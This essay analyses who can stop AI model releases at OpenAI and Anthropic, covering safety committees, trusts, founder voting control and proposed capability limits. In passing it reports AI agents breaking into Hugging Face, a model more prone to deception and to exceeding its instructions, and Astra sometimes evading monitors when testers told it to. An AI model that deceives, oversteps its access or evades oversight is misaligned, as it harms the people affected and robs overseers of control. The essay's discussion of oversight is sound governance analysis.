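In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." A director who has published his doubts will find it harder to drop them quietly. But he is one member of a committee, and one expert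 can't repeat all the tests before a launch.

### Has either body stopped a release?

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and held back some larger training runs for longer. OpenAI released Astra on September 3.

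On September 28, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that researchers had raised the security concerns behind the delay. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

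None of these accounts credits Zico Kolter's committee with the August delays. OpenAI hasn't said who decided on them, and its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, doesn't mention the committee. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, relays TechCrunch's description of the committee as having the final say on releases. The committee can halt a release, but Altman or his designee decides whether to launch. At the time of the report, Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI didn't answer TechCrunch's question about his views. The committee may have asked for the delays privately, but there is no public record of it ever blocking or delaying a release.

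Anthropic's trust hasn't either, as far as the public record shows. Its publicly known work has been choosing directors, and Amodei announced the company's November pause. The trustees may have encouraged him, but nobody has said so.

The September decision matters because researchers objected to an important product at an awkward moment and the company listened. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI's staff don't defer to Altman, because his wish for a slowdown had been public for weeks. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported his and Amodei's calls on September 12. Three days later, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety, rather than business pressure, must set the pace. A head of safety who recommended a delay that month was telling her boss something he had said he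 wanted to hear. It would have taken more independence to recommend one in May 2024, when OpenAI planned the GPT-4o launch party before the tests.

### Overlapping directors and chosen trustees

An OpenAI Foundation director who also sits on the company's board and approves a plan there would have to reverse their own decision to stop it as a foundation director. Even a director with no company seat, like Kolter, serves a foundation that owns 26% of the business, as Stokel-Walker notes. A delay that cut the company's value by $10 billion would cost the foundation $2.6 billion. Because the foundation can spend that money on good causes, a director might be more reluctant to lose it than if it were his own.

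Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement a gamble on their character. By October 2026, only one of the original five, Neil Shah, was still a trustee. Under the original design, trustees elect their successors, so the founders' influence should fade unless trustees keep choosing people like themselves.

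Someone chosen by a founder can still oppose that founder. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI with Altman and still voted to dismiss him. A trustee can also agree with the founders about safety, and they may have chosen him for that reason. His independence would matter if the founders later changed their minds about safety while he kept his original view.

### The case for a founder who can say no

Most of the safeguards so far assume that the leader wants to launch and somebody else wants to wait. But often it is investors who press for a launch. If a three-month delay takes 5% off the value of a trillion-dollar company, its shareholders lose $50 billion, while most of the people the delay protects own no shares. Dispersed shareholders can vote out directors who accept such a loss, but a founder with most of the votes can accept it and keep her job.

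In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China and gave up most of that market. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held most of the votes, so other shareholders could not force them to reverse the decision. Anthropic stated in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude became available to the public in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Anthropic's pause of November 2026 came 11 days after its shares began trading, when most chief executives would be trying to impress their new shareholders.

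A strong founder can also act quickly. A board has to assemble a majority and may have to persuade members who don't understand the test. The founder can tell staff not to release the model, and everyone will know whose decision it was. If staff tend to do what they think the founder wants, a founder who clearly wants caution will get more of it than any committee could demand.

These examples don't show that voting control was necessary. Anthropic itself is the source for the 2022 example, and it was then a small private company that may have had other reasons to wait. Nobody has reported that shareholders tried to prevent its 2026 pause. Altman has no voting control at OpenAI, yet the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra at some cost to its business. According to Huo, OpenAI also planned to delay its stock market listing, which would spare it pressure from public shareholders without giving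 anyone extra votes.

The case for strong founders also supports letting a founder stop a launch when investors are too eager, but not letting her approve one alone. Suppose she correctly holds back 95% of dangerous models. Her chance of stopping all of 20 dangerous models is only 36%. If a launch also requires the consent of a committee that catches 80% of the ones she misses, the chance rises to 82%, and she can still stop any launch.

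Voting control makes it difficult to combine a strong founder with safeguards against her dominance, because a founder who can't be outvoted can usually replace the directors who refuse her. Anthropic's design partly addresses this, because the founders' votes don't fill most of the board seats.

### Limits proposed by the people they would bind

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree to limit how far AI can exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they presented human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and passing each one would require evidence of adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than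 people AI can get* that they also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost."

Supporters of strong founders can point out that few boards would volunteer to cap their company's main product. But two founders, Altman and Brockman, argued that developers need shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind, which implies that a careful leader isn't enough.

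They didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought this meant there were no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but until somebody settles those questions, each company's leaders would decide whether it had reached a limit.

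Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Astra shows how hard that could be to decide. Three months earlier, OpenAI had released Astra after finding it harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responded that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall and that the company had added more monitoring. Reasonable people could disagree about whether such a model had crossed the limit, and someone with a product to sell shouldn't decide that alone.

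### What a founder's restraint depends on

A leader's caution can end whenever she changes her mind. Page and Brin's control had allowed Google to leave China, but in 2018, while they still held most of the votes, reporters revealed that the company was developing a censored search engine for the country. Google abandoned the project after employees and politicians protested.

Jackson makes a similar argument about GPT-6.1 Astra. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision and deserves credit, but that no private company should be making it. Some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and competitors had a strong incentive to take advantage. He wants governments to assess models before release. Officials' judgment would then replace the founder's. Officials might be slower or less expert, but they wouldn't lose customers by saying no.

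Outsiders also see restraint only when a company announces it. They can count the models a founder publicly held back, but not the ones she released despite someone's private doubts. Companies have an obvious reason to publicize their restraint. This doesn't make the announcements insincere, since OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up something valuable, but a list of them can't show how often a leader chooses caution.

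Four kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two views.

| What to find out | Favors strong founders | Favors outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Who first asked for each delay | The founder, against directors or investors | Staff, against the founder |
| Whether investors pressed for a launch | They did, and the founder's votes defeated them | Companies without a controlling founder resisted equally well |
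| What ended a pause | The safeguards met a standard set beforehand | A competitor released something better |
| What happened when a committee refused the leader | She accepted the refusal | She replaced its members or changed its powers |

Most of this evidence is in emails and board papers that the companies haven't published. Anthropic's pause is a chance to make some of it public. If the company states now which safeguards would justify resuming releases, and lets an outside reviewer confirm that those safeguards are in place, people will be able to see whether the pause ended for the reason Amodei gave for starting it.
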